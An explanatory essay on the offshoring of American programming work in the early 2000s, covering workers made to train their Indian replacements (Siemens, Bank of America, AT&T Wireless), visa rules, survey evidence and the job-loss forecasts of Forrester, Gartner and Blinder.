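# Offshore outsourcing, the skills expected of programmers, and the comparison with AI

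## What was offshore outsourcing, and why did it reach American programmers around 2000?

Offshore outsourcing means paying a company in another country to do work that a business used to do itself or buy at home. American manufacturers had been moving factory work abroad for decades. Around 2000 the practice spread to office work, and programming was among the first office jobs to move, especially to India. Some employers also asked their own programmers to train their replacements. In August 2003 the Associated Press reporter Rachel Konrad wrote about several of these programmers in a story that CBS News published as *Training Your Own Replacement*. The episode is an obvious precedent for language models, the AI systems that now write code, but whether it is a good one depends on details that people often left out of the argument at the time.

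### Outsourcing, offshoring and captive centres

Outsourcing means paying another firm, in any country, to do work that a company's own staff used to do. Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to an outside firm or to the company's own office there, which is called a captive centre.

*Inside Outsourcing in India* (Overby, 2003) describes how United Technologies, the Connecticut conglomerate that owned Otis elevators and Pratt & Whitney engines, used all of these arrangements at once. It paid Computer Sciences Corporation, an American firm, to run its help desk, networks and mainframes, which is outsourcing without offshoring. It paid Wipro, an Indian firm, to write and maintain software for Otis from Bangalore, which is both. Otis also had its own development centre in Pune, with 70 employees, which is offshoring without outsourcing. Wipro later formed a permanent team that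 worked only on Otis projects. Its staff worked for Wipro, so it was not a captive centre, although it resembled one.

People in the public debate rarely kept these apart. *International Trade* (2004), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found no accepted definition of offshoring. People disagreed about whether an American job had to disappear for the work to count as offshored. A company that opens an office in Bangalore and keeps all its American employees has offshored under some definitions but not others, so any count of "jobs offshored" depends on the definition used.

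The contractor's location matters a good deal to the worker who loses the job. Levine (2008), in *Offshoring (a.k.a. Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Insecurity Among U.S. Workers*, pointed out that a displaced worker can sometimes follow the work to an American contractor, perhaps for lower pay and fewer benefits. When the contractor is overseas, none of the contracted-out jobs are available to that worker, though someone at home still has to write and supervise the contracts.

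### Why software could move

Before the 1990s, exporting software work was mostly impractical. John Doucette, the chief information officer of United Technologies, told Overby about sending coding to India more than a decade earlier, when he worked at General Electric. He said the telecommunications were terrible and moving files back and forth was awful. GAO's *Offshoring* (2006) reports that American firms wanting Indian programmers either invested in an affiliate in India or brought the programmers to the United States to work on site.

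Data links then became cheap because telecom companies had built far more capacity than anyone needed. A circuit between New York and Los Angeles that cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 cost less than $150,000 in early 2002, according to InternetNews' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*. Prices on routes to India may have moved differently, but capacity there grew. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Researcher says India's bandwidth capacity surging* (2004) put the country's undersea cable capacity at 31 gigabits per second in 2001 and expected 541 by the end of 2004. Most of that growth came after the work had begun to move, so the new cables explain the later acceleration better than the start. The early exporters relied partly on satellite links, which the Indian government provided, along with reliable electricity and tax exemptions, in the software technology parks it set up from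 1990.

Programming was also unusually easy to do from a distance because its product is a file. Business studies that GAO reviewed in 2004 found that work is easiest to move when people can put its content into standard digital form, split the process into documented steps, and do it without meeting the customer. Writing code to a finished specification meets these conditions, but working out what the customer wants does not. India's market shares support this. Dossani and Kenney (2008), in *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering*, give India 16.4 percent of world spending on applications development in 2003, and less than 1 percent of spending on consulting, which involves system design and understanding clients.

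By then programmers everywhere used much the same personal computers, programming languages and network protocols, so a team in one country could continue working on another team's files. *Global IT Outsourcing* (2003) describes a project split between Mumbai and the English town of Trowbridge. The Indian programmers sent their finished code to the Trowbridge server before going home, around lunchtime in Britain. The staff in Britain had the afternoon to test it and write specifications for the Indian team to collect the next morning.

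Many American firms first got to know Indian suppliers because of the year-2000 problem. Older programs stored the year as two digits, and companies had to find and repair the affected code before 1 January 2000. The repairs required older, less fashionable skills, and American programmers were scarce at the time. Sturgeon, Levy and colleagues (2006), in *Services Offshoring Working Group Final Report*, say that this work brought Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys some of their first large contracts. They quote an Infosys director, Phaneesh Murthy, who recalled that the shortage had forced medium-sized firms to deal with Indian suppliers they would otherwise have ignored, and that the suppliers later won other business from them.

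The suppliers could meet the demand because India was training large numbers of engineers, many of them English speakers. The Indian software association, cited in GAO's 2006 study, counted 215,000 engineering graduates in 2003–04, of whom 141,000 had specialised in information technology. American investors also pressed for offshoring. *Globalization and Offshoring of Software* (Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi), a report by a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, mentions venture capital firms that insisted on it so that the companies they financed would spend their cash more slowly.

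### The wage gap

None of this would have mattered much without a difference in pay. The CBS News version of the AP story puts the average American programmer at about $60 an hour in wages and benefits, and Indian workers at roughly one-sixth of that, or about $10. Other estimates from the time differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *India winning higher-status jobs from US* (2003) gave average salaries of $63,331 in the US and $5,880 in India, a ratio of nearly eleven to one, while GAO cited an estimate that American programmers' hourly wages were up to three times those of Indian programmers. Some of the variation must come from comparing different things, such as hourly pay with annual salaries, or pay with and without benefits. Indian programmers were clearly paid less, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

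Companies saved much less than the difference in wages. A firm that paid programmers one-sixth as much would save 83 percent on each with no other costs, but one software company in GAO's study reported saving 40 to 45 percent per overseas employee. Otis spent $420,000 on the move to Wipro's permanent team and, according to Overby, needed a year to earn it back. A quarter of the team worked at Otis, where Wipro's staff cost more. The wage gap was still large enough to cover these extra costs, and Otis saved $1.4 million a year after the first year.

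### The dot-com collapse

Offshoring accelerated just as the job market for programmers collapsed. Internet shares began to fall sharply in 2000, and the American economy was in recession from March to November 2001. Employment in computer systems design, which builds software and systems for other companies, had grown by 11.1 percent a year during the preceding boom, compared with 1.7 percent for all nonfarm jobs. From March 2001 to June 2004 it fell by 5.7 percent a year. GAO took the earlier boom as a sign that at least some of the later losses came from the bubble bursting.

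The crash also changed how offshoring affected American workers. During the boom, companies could not find enough programmers and used Indian programmers to add to their American staff. After the crash, Indian programmers more often replaced American ones, according to Balatchandirane, Blasgen and colleagues in *The Country Perspective*, a chapter of the computing society's report.

Suppose a bank loses revenue in 2002, cuts its software budget and sends the maintenance of an old system to Bangalore. Without the recession the bank might have kept its team, and without the Indian supplier it might have made smaller cuts or dropped the system altogether. Levine says the recession prompted employers to look abroad for savings. If that is right, the job losses cannot simply be divided between the recession and offshoring. Automation may also have contributed, since Dossani and Kenney note that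 software tools had by then automated much routine programming.

Recorded American imports of computer and data processing services from India rose from $8 million in 1997 to $133 million in 2000, then fell to $76 million in 2002, while programmers were losing their jobs. The fall is only weak evidence that offshoring caused few of those losses, because the figures in GAO's study leave out what companies bought from their own captive centres, and year-2000 repairs had probably inflated the peak. The federal government had no data series that directly measured offshoring or its effects, as Nextgov's *Scant data on overseas outsourcing* (2005) reported from a later GAO study.

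Sturgeon and colleagues date the serious offshoring of basic coding to 1998, when jobs were plentiful and few people paid attention. By the autumn of 2002, the press and politicians were arguing about it fiercely. Offshoring had grown in between, but so had the number of unemployed programmers. Moshe Vardi, who co-chaired the computing society's task force, recalled in Communications of the ACM that the dot-com and telecom crashes had already sharply reduced enrolments in computing before the offshoring scare pushed them down again.

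### The visas of 2003

Immigration rules mattered to offshore outsourcing because someone had to learn the old system from the people who ran it before the work could move, usually by sitting beside them. Otis brought in a few of the people who would later work offshore, paired them with staff or vendors who knew each application, and had them write the documentation.

Companies used two temporary visas, the H-1B and the L-1, to bring foreign workers to American offices. The H-1B, for skilled workers, had an annual cap, which was due to fall from 195,000 to 65,000 on 1 October 2003, and employers had to pay the prevailing American wage. The L-1 let a company transfer its own employees from a foreign office to an American one for up to seven years, to learn the corporate culture or to bring in "specialized knowledge". It had no cap, and the company could keep paying the wage of the home country.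 The State Department issued 28,098 L-1 visas in the six months to March 2003, nearly 7 percent more than a year before, according to CBS News. Many technology companies got their foreign workers through consulting firms such as Tata, Infosys and Wipro, so a foreign worker in an American company's office might be employed by an Indian supplier.

In principle, then, a programmer paid $10 an hour could sit in an American office and learn the job of a colleague who cost $60. It is unclear how often this happened. Intel told the AP that it paid for its L-1 workers' housing, cars and medical care, that this package cost significantly more than hiring an American, and that the training led to no American layoffs. But an Indian trade association and an American one both conceded that some companies exploited loopholes, and the American one had just advised its members to pay the prevailing wage.

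It was unclear whether stricter visas would keep the work in America. Sturgeon and colleagues report the argument that a shortage of skilled workers there would push more work abroad, and the opposing argument that the visas sped up offshoring by giving foreign workers hands-on experience with their clients' systems.

### Who counts as a programmer

In American statistics, a computer programmer is someone who mainly turns other people's designs into working code. A software developer, called a "software engineer" in older tables, also designs the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, part of a career guide, gives median pay in 2024 of $98,670 for programmers and $131,450 for the group that includes developers and software testers. It lists only 121,200 programmer jobs that year.

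The distinction between programmers and developers matters because employment in the two occupations diverged. Dossani and Kenney report that programmer jobs fell from 570,000 in 1995 to about 450,000 in 2005, while the software workforce as a whole grew by 7 percent a year. Programming took less training, paid less and was easier to send abroad. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that the two jobs' duties overlap in some businesses and that programmers can become developers with experience. A drop in the number of programmers therefore includes both people who lost their jobs and people who got a promotion or a new title, and a rise in the number of developers can completely obscure the job losses.

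The count also depends on the method. In the household survey, government interviewers ask a sample of homes each month who is working and at what. The survey includes freelancers and counts each person once, however many jobs they hold. But few of the sampled households include a programmer, so the monthly figure for a single occupation fluctuates a lot. The employer surveys ask businesses about the jobs on their payrolls. Their samples are much larger, but they miss the self-employed, who held 6 percent of programmer jobs in 2024. A programmer who loses a bank job and starts freelancing is therefore no longer counted in the employer surveys but still counts as a working programmer in the household survey.

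Employer figures also sort jobs either by industry, whatever the person does, or by occupation, and the two are easy to confuse. The steep fall in computer systems design after 2001 is an industry figure, so it includes that industry's managers and salespeople but excludes programmers at banks and manufacturers. Even in 2024, only 31 percent of programmers worked in that industry. Occupational figures would be the better guide, but Sturgeon and colleagues complained in 2006 that the government did not publish them as a consistent series.

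## What happened to programmers who were told to train their replacements?

Most of the programmers whose cases reached the press did the training, got some extra weeks or months of pay for it, and then lost their jobs. No official figures cover the practice, so the evidence consists of interviews, testimony to Congress and one survey. Much of it came from people campaigning against offshoring. Their cases may not be typical, though their campaigning is no reason to disbelieve them.

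### The programmers in the AP story

Scott Kirwin, 36, of Wilmington, Delaware, was a contract programmer at a large investment bank. *Workers asked to train foreign replacements* (Armour, 2006), a USA Today report first published in April 2004, names the bank as J.P. Morgan Chase, which declined to comment. Kirwin had worked there for about three years and survived several rounds of layoffs when he learned Indian programmers would take over his work. He could keep his pay temporarily if he trained them. According to the AP story on CBS News, the bank called this "knowledge acquisition", and Kirwin felt the job market was too bad for anyone to object. The bank laid him off in April 2003. He sent out 225 résumés before he found a temporary job at a smaller bank, with no benefits and 20 percent less pay.

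Kevin Sherman's case fits the story's title less well. Sherman, a 47-year-old programmer in Ohio, earned $62,000 a year on contract with a consulting firm called Manifest. In 1999 and 2000 he taught several dozen Indian workers to build and maintain databases. He was not laid off but quit when his next assignment was to fix the trainees' broken PCs, and he had been unemployed for two years when the AP interviewed him. Manifest's president, Nancy Matijasich, said that skills were scarce in the 1990s and that the firm stopped bringing in such workers once the year-2000 threat had passed. If so, the people Sherman trained may have been additional staff rather than replacements, and the crash probably contributed more to his long unemployment than the training did.

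Michael Emmons, a 41-year-old software developer, moved from California to Florida in 2001 to help Siemens, the German engineering group, combine several software systems into one. He and a dozen colleagues ended up teaching their Indian replacements how to connect the systems. He quit after Siemens told him his position would end, then lobbied politicians to abolish the L-1 visa.

### Siemens

The Siemens case is the best documented because two laid-off workers described it to Congress. Fluno (2003) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Ms. Patricia Fluno* that about 15 programmers and analysts at two Florida offices received layoff letters dated 19 April 2002. Outsourcing companies interviewed the staff in May and June and were surprised to hear that the staff already had leaving dates. In the last week of June, Siemens announced that it had chosen Tata Consultancy Services. Tata's employees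 arrived on 1 July and immediately began asking the programmers how they did their jobs. The layoffs started on 15 July and were due to finish on 30 August, so the first to leave had two weeks to explain their work and the last had two months.

A Siemens manager told Fluno that the replacements cost one-third as much. She put the average salary of the 15 at $75,000, which would mean a saving of about $750,000 a year before the costs of the move. She also said that Tata paid its programmers $36,000 a year, including $24,000 for living expenses. Tata acknowledged paying some of the replacements $36,000, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that a union official cited at a later hearing (House Committee on International Relations, *L Visas*, 2004). The local pay range for a basic programmer started at $37,794.

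Fluno told the House committee that the people she trained were obviously new to the programming language, and that one had received a week of basic training before coming to America. The L-1 visa was meant for workers with specialised knowledge, and industry representatives at the Senate hearing agreed that her case very likely broke its rules, according to Internet News' *High Tech Worker Visas Come Under Fire*.

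Emmons said in a statement to the House committee that Siemens promised its employees severance if they stayed and trained their successors. It offered none to Emmons, who had worked there for six years as a self-employed contractor. He stayed because he was worried about medical care for his disabled daughter, then left 20 days before his final date for a job that paid much less.

### Bank of America and AT&T Wireless

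Vaas (2002), in *Fair Trade on Jobs?*, interviewed a former Bank of America programmer in Charlotte, North Carolina, under the name of Tom. When the bank outsourced software support for its human resources department to Exult, a California company, Tom received severance and followed his job to the contractor, as Levine said some displaced workers could. He worked in the same building for the same salary, in the mid-$60,000s. A year later the work was moving to two Indian companies, and Tom had to help train 30 of their programmers. He was one of 70 former Bank of America support staff who were to lose their jobs when the training ended in May 2002.

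Another Bank of America programmer, Kevin Flanagan, killed himself in 2003 after the bank laid him off in Concord, California. He too had trained foreign workers. Members of Congress and other programmers made his death a symbol of the issue. His father told Armour that losing the job was the defining event in his son's decision, but that his son had also been unable to cope with other issues. The bank said it was very saddened by the death. It also said it helped employees find other work, and that the jobs it had moved overseas were less than half of 1 percent of a workforce of more than 180,000.

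In November 2003, the Seattle Post-Intelligencer reported that consultants from Tata and Wipro were working at an office of AT&T Wireless, a mobile phone company near Seattle with about 3,800 people in information technology. Softpanorama's *Bulletin of Skeptical Views on Offshoring, 2003* (2003) reprints the article. An employee who worked with the consultants and expected a layoff notice in January said it felt like "talking to your hangman". He thought up to 70 percent of the technology staff could lose their jobs. The company said it had made no decisions yet, but Tata already had a 26-page "Knowledge Transfer Plan" covering schedules and staffing. The newspaper got the plan from the Washington Alliance of Technology Workers (WashTech), a union campaigning against offshoring.

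### How a knowledge transfer worked

Companies called this kind of handover a knowledge transfer, and it usually had four stages. First the departing staff explained their systems, and someone wrote the explanations down. Then the newcomers shadowed the staff, sitting beside them and watching them work. Next the newcomers did the work themselves while the departing staff corrected them. Finally the newcomers took over, often from India, although some might stay in the American office. At Siemens the newcomers did much of the writing in the first stage. Emmons found about 800 of Tata's project documents on a shared drive, including descriptions of what the Americans had taught, and sent copies to members of Congress and federal agencies.

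In *Train Your Own Replacement*, a 2004 discussion on Slashdot, a website popular with programmers, one commenter described helping to manage the transfer of a company's accounting work to India. The Indian accountants spent four weeks documenting everything, then four weeks doing the work while the existing staff watched. After that, they worked from India for four weeks while people in America checked the results. The commenter said that nobody directly lost a job, because the company had other openings, and that the company ended up with much better documentation than before.

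Some knowledge is easy to hand over this way. A competent newcomer to a payroll program, for example, can learn in days where the files are, when the program runs, how to restart it and what its common error messages mean. Much of this is in the code or the manuals. It is harder to learn why one line of code treats a single factory's pension deductions differently, or which error message everyone ignores because it has always been harmless. The person who wrote the line may have forgotten that it needs explaining, and the newcomer does not know to ask. Shadowing helps because the newcomer sees what people do as well as what they remember to mention, but it covers only what comes up during those weeks, so a handover in July and August, like the one at Siemens, misses the year-end accounts.

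The departing staff also had little reason to volunteer information. The company could check that they turned up and answered questions, but not easily whether they left something out. Several people on Slashdot suggested deliberately training the replacements badly. Some were obviously joking, and there is no good evidence that many programmers did it. A programmer could do nearly as much damage by answering every question truthfully and saying nothing else.

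According to Koch (2004), in *AT&T Wireless Self-Destructs*, a botched upgrade of the company's customer-service software cost it thousands of new customers and an estimated $100 million in revenue. Koch concluded that outsourcing in the middle of such a project can be disastrous. Techdirt's *How AT&T Wireless Self-Destructed In A Few Easy Steps* (2004) highlights Koch's report that employees had heard they should "Come in every day and expect to be fired". But Koch also stressed that a project with a fixed deadline needs an alternative plan, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole $100 million loss to the planned outsourcing.

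### Train or refuse

Employers often said the training was voluntary. WatchMark, a telecommunications software company in Bellevue, Washington, laid off 17 software testers in 2003 and hired replacements in India. Sixteen of the 17 helped train them. Myra Bronstein, one of the testers, told Armour that managers announced the layoffs on a Friday and said the replacements would be in the office on Monday. She believed she would probably lose her severance if she refused to train them. A WatchMark spokeswoman said the company offered separation packages to everyone, whether or not they took part in the training, and gave extra incentives to those who did.

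These accounts conflict on whether severance was conditional, and the cost of refusing depends heavily on that. In a hypothetical case, a programmer earns $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month, and the employer wants two months of training. Severance is two months' pay, there is a $3,000 bonus for training, and anyone who refuses has to leave at once. The salary is Fluno's estimate for Siemens, but the other terms are invented.

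| | Trains the replacement | Refuses, severance conditional | Refuses, severance guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay during the handover | $12,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Severance | $12,500 | $0 | $12,500 |
| Training bonus | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $28,000 | $0 | $12,500 |

If severance is conditional, a programmer who refuses loses $28,000, or about four and a half months' pay. Leaving at once would make financial sense only if it led to an equally well-paid job at least that much sooner. If severance is guaranteed, the new job would have to come about two and a half months sooner. Few people could count on either in 2003. WashTech's president, Marcus Courtney, testified that Stephen Gentry, a programmer who trained his Indian replacement at Boeing, sent out 500 résumés in 18 months and got three callbacks (Courtney, 2005, *Testimony of Marcus Courtney*).

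Emmons was a contractor with no severance to lose. Staying would have earned him only his contractor's pay, so once he had another job, he had no reason to stay until the final date. An employer that wanted its contractors to stay to the end would have had to offer them something too.

On these numbers Siemens could have afforded to pay much more for the training. A $3,000 bonus for each of 15 people comes to $45,000, which a saving of $750,000 a year would cover in about three weeks. The company needed what the programmers knew, but a single refusal would not have stopped the handover, since the company could ask the others. They might have got better terms by refusing together, but few of them had a union that could organise this. WashTech was the best known of those trying. Seattle Weekly's *The Outsourcing Source* says it had 460 dues-paying members but had set up only a handful of bargaining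 units, covering about a dozen people.

### Would refusing have cost them unemployment benefits?

Bronstein also believed that she would be ineligible for unemployment benefits if she refused or quit. The summary at the top of the Slashdot discussion turned this into a general rule that anyone who refused to train a replacement would lose both severance and benefits.

This claim was too strong. Federal law does not require severance, so it was largely up to the employer, but state officials decide who gets unemployment benefits, and the rules vary by state. Under Minnesota's rules, which one commenter quoted, people could lose benefits if they quit without a good reason caused by the employer, or if the employer fired them for misconduct, which included insubordination. An employer could have called a refusal to train someone insubordination. The worker could have replied that the job had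 never included teaching, although another commenter pointed out that many job descriptions end with "any other assigned tasks".

Someone else in the discussion had quit in 2001, when his employer, which was outsourcing to Russia, wanted to cut his pay by 40 percent and have him work from midnight to 8 a.m. He received full benefits. Those changes were much harsher than a few weeks of training, so his case does not show that Bronstein would have won. In 2004 union members were still lobbying for a guarantee that people who quit rather than train a replacement would get benefits, which suggests that the existing rules did not clearly provide one.

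Losing unemployment benefits would also have cost less than losing severance, at least for well-paid programmers. At an illustrative $300 a week for 26 weeks, benefits would total $7,800, compared with $12,500 in severance in the example above. But a worker who thought both were at stake and had a weekend to decide would probably not have risked refusing.

### The employers' side

Employers told Armour that they needed the training for a smooth transition and that lower wages abroad kept them competitive. The companies in the AP story instead mostly defended bringing foreign staff to America. Intel's spokeswoman, Gail Dundas, said that if someone did something really well, the company wanted the person doing similar work abroad to "learn from the master", who would keep the same job. If accurate, this is a fair defence of Intel, but it does not apply to companies that laid off the employees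 who did the training.

Texas Instruments, which brought in electrical engineers on L-1 visas, said American universities were producing fewer American-born engineers. That could explain why it hired abroad, but not why other companies replaced programmers they already had. Sunil Mehta of NASSCOM, the Indian software companies' association, said the L-1 programme had created about 1.5 million American jobs since 1970. The AP gave no source for the number, and even if it is right, the people who lost their jobs may not have got the new ones.

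Harris Miller, president of the American trade association, conceded more before the House committee in 2004. He said that being a computer programmer did not by itself amount to specialised knowledge and that the government should tighten the definition. He also said that information technology employment had doubled from 1995 to 2000 and had since fallen by only 10 percent, leaving 90 percent more jobs than in 1995. A 10 percent fall after a doubling actually leaves 80 percent more, but this does not change his broader point that the losses were small compared with the earlier growth.

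Outsourcing did not always lead to layoffs, at least when a company had other work for its programmers. RadioShack, an electronics retailer, hired Cognizant, an outsourcing company with staff in India, to maintain several systems. RadioShack told Vaas that no one had lost a job as a result and that it was retraining 60 of its 512 technology staff in project management and analysis.

### How common was it?

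Newspapers and websites repeated a figure from a WashTech study. Armour reported that almost one in five technology workers had lost a job, or knew someone who had, after training a foreign worker, and called the study the first to quantify the practice.

The survey does not show whether losing a job after training a replacement was rare or fairly common, because its question combined people this had happened to with people who only knew someone it had happened to. Dozens of colleagues can know about a single layoff. If 1 percent of technology workers had lost a job this way, and each worker knew 20 others well enough to have heard about it, the chance that none of those 21 people was affected would be 0.99 to the power of 21, or about 81 percent. The other 19 percent, almost one in five, would answer yes. But the cases were concentrated in particular companies, so for any given rate fewer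 people would have known someone affected, and the true rate could have been well above 1 percent.

WashTech had an interest in a high number, but it commissioned a polling firm, Evans/McDonough, to conduct the survey. The firm questioned 410 technology workers over the web in December 2003. According to the survey report, which a forum user, Astrocloud (2004), copied out, 41 percent of them called themselves Republicans and 26 percent Democrats, so they do not look like a group of union activists. The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the choice of respondents.

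Another poll shows how much results can depend on whether workers are asked about themselves or about people they know. In a May 2004 poll of American workers by the Employment Law Alliance (2004), a network of employment lawyers, 6 percent said they had lost a job because the work went overseas, while 30 percent said a relative, friend or colleague had. If the same ratio applied to WashTech's respondents, about 3 or 4 percent would have lost a job after training a foreign worker. This is a very rough guess, because the Alliance's poll covered all occupations and did not ask about training.

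Even the 6 percent is hard to believe. The poll had nearly 600 respondents (Higuera, 2004, *Workers not happy about offshoring*), so 6 percent is fewer than 40 people. Across the whole American workforce, it would mean about 8 million lost jobs. In the best-known forecast of the time, less than half that many jobs would go abroad over the next fifteen years. Some of the 6 percent may have lost factory jobs years earlier, and others may have blamed offshoring for a layoff that had another cause.

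The individual cases also cannot show how common the practice was, because campaigners helped choose them. WashTech gave reporters leaked documents and put them in touch with workers. Seattle Weekly called Bronstein a "media phenomenon", and BLET, a railway workers' union, reported that she also appeared in a television advertisement by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The cases do show that several large employers told workers to train their replacements, and did so in broadly similar ways.

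Workers were told to train their replacements both before and after the L-1 dispute. Darrell Rathburn, a software developer in Ohio, told Armour that he had trained his replacements as early as 1998. Courtney testified in January 2005 that IBM managers had discussed, on an internal call about personnel, making American employees train replacements from China. In 2014 and 2015, Disney laid off about 250 technology workers in Florida, some of whom first had to train replacements who had come on H-1B visas. The H-1B's prevailing-wage rule therefore did not stop the practice.

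## How many programming jobs went offshore, and how good were the forecasts?

Nobody counted the programming jobs that left the United States. Estimates from the time suggest that 1 to 3 percent of American information technology jobs went offshore each year in the early 2000s, fewer than the headlines implied. But the number of full-time computer programmers fell by 29 percent between 2000 and 2003 and did not recover. Offshoring probably caused some of that fall, though it is hard to say how much.

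### What Forrester and Gartner forecast

The most quoted forecast, made by the market research firm Forrester in November 2002, was that 3.3 million American service jobs would move offshore by 2015. Vaas (2003), in *Offshore Outsourcing*, reported that about 472,632 of these, or one in seven, would be computer-related.

In May 2004, Forrester raised its total forecast slightly, to 3.4 million jobs, because the government had updated the job counts behind it. Forrester raised its near-term forecast much more, from 588,000 jobs to 830,000 by the end of 2005. It also estimated that 315,000 jobs had moved by the end of 2003, less than 1 percent of the jobs in the affected categories. About a third of the jobs that had moved were in information technology. According to Management-Issues, Forrester put the number of these information technology jobs at 102,000 in 2003 and forecast 181,000 by the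 end of 2005 and 542,000 by 2015.

Forrester's analysts surveyed companies, took briefings from suppliers and made four trips to India to meet offshore firms. They graded each type of job by how easily it could move offshore and drew growth curves for the grades. The suppliers knew their own plans well but had good reason to talk up their growth. Gaps in government data make the forecast for 2015 hard to check even now.

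Gartner, another research firm, forecast in July 2003 that one in ten jobs at American technology vendors and service providers would move to emerging markets, along with one in 20 technology jobs at other companies, according to InternetNews' *Gartner Says Tech Jobs Will Continue to Move Overseas* (2003). A bank's programmers were in the one-in-20 group. People often remember the forecast more broadly, as "one in ten US technology jobs by the end of 2004". The Los Angeles Times' *Report Looks at Tech Job Losses* (2003), a Reuters report, kept the distinction between the two groups but said the jobs "could" move, not that they would. Global Custodian's *One In Ten US Technology Jobs Could Move To India Or Russia* dropped the distinction in its headline, but its text gave the overall figure of 500,000 out of 10.3 million technology jobs in 2003 and 2004, or about 5 percent.

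This forecast covered only 17 months, so it should be easier to check. In 2004 Gartner's Diane Morello told Datamation that 5 percent or fewer of American information technology jobs had gone offshore so far. That estimate is too vague to be much use, because 5 percent of the 10.3 million jobs is 515,000, which would make the forecast about right, but "or fewer" also allows for 100,000.

Other estimates were closer to 100,000. Woodie (2004), in *Gartner*, cites a study by the Information Technology Association of America, the trade group led by Harris Miller, which put the loss at 104,000 technology jobs between 2000 and 2003, close to Forrester's 102,000. That was about 3 percent of technology jobs, or 1 percent a year or slightly less, while Gartner had forecast about 2.5 percent. Offshoring was accelerating, so the 2004 rate may have been higher than the earlier average, but Gartner's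 number still looks two or three times too high.

Woodie reports that Gartner's chief executive, Michael Fleisher, told a conference in 2004 that companies that wanted to survive should consider moving technology jobs offshore. Gartner was by then forecasting that a quarter of traditional American information technology jobs would be offshore by 2010. Morello said that some of these would be new jobs in new overseas offices, so the forecast did not mean that a quarter of American staff would be laid off. John Challenger, who ran a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, called the forecast alarmist because he expected small and medium-sized businesses to create too many technology jobs at home for it to come true.

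### How Blinder's index works

In *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, the economist Alan Blinder (2009) estimated that 22 to 29 percent of the American jobs that existed in 2004, or 29 to 38 million, could be done from abroad, either already or within a decade or two. He expected only a fraction of them to move, so his estimate does not contradict Forrester's forecast that 3.4 million jobs would move.

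Blinder scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100, using up to three questions about each:

1. Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States? A child-care worker or a dentist must, so these jobs score 25 or less and count as impossible to offshore.
2. If not, must the worker be physically close to the rest of the work unit? A proofreader need not be, so this job scores between 76 and 100.
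3. If so, must the whole unit be in the United States? If it must, the job scores 26 to 50. If the unit could move abroad together, as a factory can, the job scores 51 to 75.

Blinder and his research assistant then chose a score within each range, using O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes the tasks in each occupation. Jobs that involved a lot of caring, selling or other personal contact got lower scores. Computer programmers scored 100, tied with data entry keyers for the highest score. Software engineers scored 74, which under Blinder's rules means they have to work near their colleagues, but the whole team could be abroad.

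The estimate ranges from 22 to 29 percent of employment, depending on the cut-off score. Counting jobs that score above 50 gives 22.2 percent, a cut-off of 37 gives 25.6 percent, and a cut-off of 26 gives 29.0 percent. Blinder thought the upper half of the range was more likely. Programmers score above all three cut-offs.

The scores only rank jobs, so a score of 100 does not mean that a programmer's job was certain to move offshore, or twice as likely to move as a job that scored 50. Blinder also admitted that the scores were largely his own judgement. He had tried to calculate them mechanically from O*NET but got absurd results, such as telemarketing being one of the hardest jobs to offshore.

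To check his judgement, Blinder hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations separately. He says they agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all in roughly 80 percent of cases, although the counts he prints come to 73 percent. Among the jobs both considered offshorable, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. In a larger exercise, 901 Harvard business students rated the occupations in teams, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's scores. The students thought between 21 and 42 percent of jobs were offshorable.

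Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics made their own index, described in Moncarz, Wolf and Wright (2008), *Service-providing occupations, offshoring, and the labor market*. It gives an occupation one to four points on each of four criteria: how easily the work can be sent electronically, how little contact it needs with other types of workers, how little local knowledge it needs, and how routine it is. Programmers scored 16, the maximum, and software engineers scored 9 or 10, depending on the type. So both indexes put programmers at the top and software engineers well below them.

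The indexes rated computer systems analysts, who work out what a system should do, very differently. Blinder gave them 93 out of 100, while the Bureau gave them 6 out of 16, among the lowest scores for jobs that could move at all. The Bureau's questions cover how much analysts need to talk to other departments, and its score looks closer to what employers did. In a 2007 survey, over 30 percent of the firms that offshored any work had sent programming or software development abroad, and 15.5 percent had sent systems analysis.

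### How many people lost a job

The best-known estimate of actual losses comes from the computing society's task force, in which Aspray and colleagues put them at 2 to 3 percent of the information technology workforce a year. That would be 60,000 to 90,000 jobs in a workforce of 3 million. But they acknowledged that almost all the estimates available to them came from consulting firms, so their figure is hardly independent of forecasts like Forrester's.

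The 2007 survey was better evidence because the researchers asked workers directly. In *How Offshoring Affects IT Workers*, Tambe and Hitt analysed answers from 6,704 full-time employees in many occupations and a separate survey of about 3,000 hiring managers. About 8 percent of the information technology workers said they had at some point lost a job because of offshoring, twice the rate among other workers.

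The 8 percent is a cumulative figure up to 2007, so it cannot be compared directly with an annual rate. Tambe and Hitt assumed that serious offshoring began in 2000 and divided by seven years, which gives about 1.1 percent a year. In other surveys, annual staff turnover in information technology was 10 to 15 percent. In a department of 1,000 people, 100 to 150 would therefore leave in a typical year, about 11 of them because of offshoring. Turnover includes people who quit for better jobs, so the comparison is a poor guide to how badly those 11 people fared.

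This rate is lower than the task force's 2 to 3 percent partly because some counts of offshored jobs include new jobs abroad that put no American worker out of work. Companies can also move a job abroad when someone retires, without laying anyone off.

The survey also missed some of the people it was meant to find. It covered only people in full-time work, so it left out a programmer who lost a job in 2002 and was still unemployed in 2007, and it counted one who had become an estate agent under the new occupation. Suppose the true rate was 2 percent a year, so that 140 of every 1,000 information technology workers had lost a job to offshoring by 2007. For the survey to show 8 percent, about 65 of those 140 would have to have left the field or have no full-time job. That is a large share, but it is possible after a crash as bad as the one in 2001. The true rate was probably somewhat above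 1 percent a year.

Liu and Trefler (2008), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, used government surveys of the same people, taken in March of two consecutive years, between 1996 and 2006. They matched each person's occupation and industry to trade in services with China and India, then tested whether workers more exposed to that trade changed occupation or industry more often, spent more time unemployed or earned less. Buying services from China and India had either no effect or a small negative effect on these outcomes. Selling American services to those countries had small positive effects, at least as large as the negative ones.

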